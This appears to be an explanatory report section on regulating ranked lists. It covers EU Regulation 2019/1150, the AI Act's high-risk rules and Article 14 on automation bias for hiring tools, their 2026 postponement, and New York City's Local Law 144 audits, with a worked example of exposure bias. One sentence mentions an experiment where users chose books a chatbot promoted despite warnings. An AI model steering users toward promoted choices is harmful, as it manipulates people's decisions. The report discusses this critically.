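EU Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, requires online marketplaces to tell the businesses that sell through them the main factors that determine their ranking, and why those factors matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. Both must also disclose whether a business can pay for a higher place, but they do not have to reveal their algorithms.

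This could help a hotel owner work out why the hotel ranks low. It is less likely to change how customers read the list, since few will look for the explanation. In the shopping game, even a clear statement that the order was random made no detectable difference. The regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers, so it would not normally cover a job applicant in a recruiter's list.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because it overlaps with newer laws. The changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 were separate from this proposal and did not repeal the regulation.

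### The AI Act and hiring

The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and candidate selection, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). The Act covers specified uses and not all AI in the workplace, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Those uses include software that analyses or filters job applications, or evaluates candidates.

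The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

If a hiring tool is already on the market before the December 2027 date, these duties will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an older, largely unchanged ranking tool without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

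Article 14 comes closest to dealing with trust bias. Companies must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the output, ignore or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Trust bias towards a software ranking is one form of automation bias.

It is uncertain how much awareness would help. The banner about biased search results roughly halved the shift in votes, but many people in the e-book experiment still chose the books the chatbot promoted, even after being warned. Knowing about over-reliance also does not make anyone read further down the list. Article 14 does not require a particular order or layout, so companies could try to comply through training, warnings, uncertainty displays or some combination.

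The 2026 amendment may also make it easier to check rankings for discrimination. A company needs data on ethnicity to find out whether candidates from an ethnic minority tend to rank lower, but EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The amendment allows more companies that develop or use AI systems to process it to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary.

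### New York City's audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool that ranks people can meet that test.

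For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio, where 1 means the two groups did equally well. If the tool selects people instead of scoring them, the auditor compares the share of each group that was selected.

A ranking can get a perfect result on the score test and still give one group much more attention. Suppose twelve candidates have different scores, with group A at ranks 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 and group B at the other six. Three people from each group are above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But group A gets about 53% more exposure by the standard formula, and an employer who reads only the first three applications will see nobody from group B.
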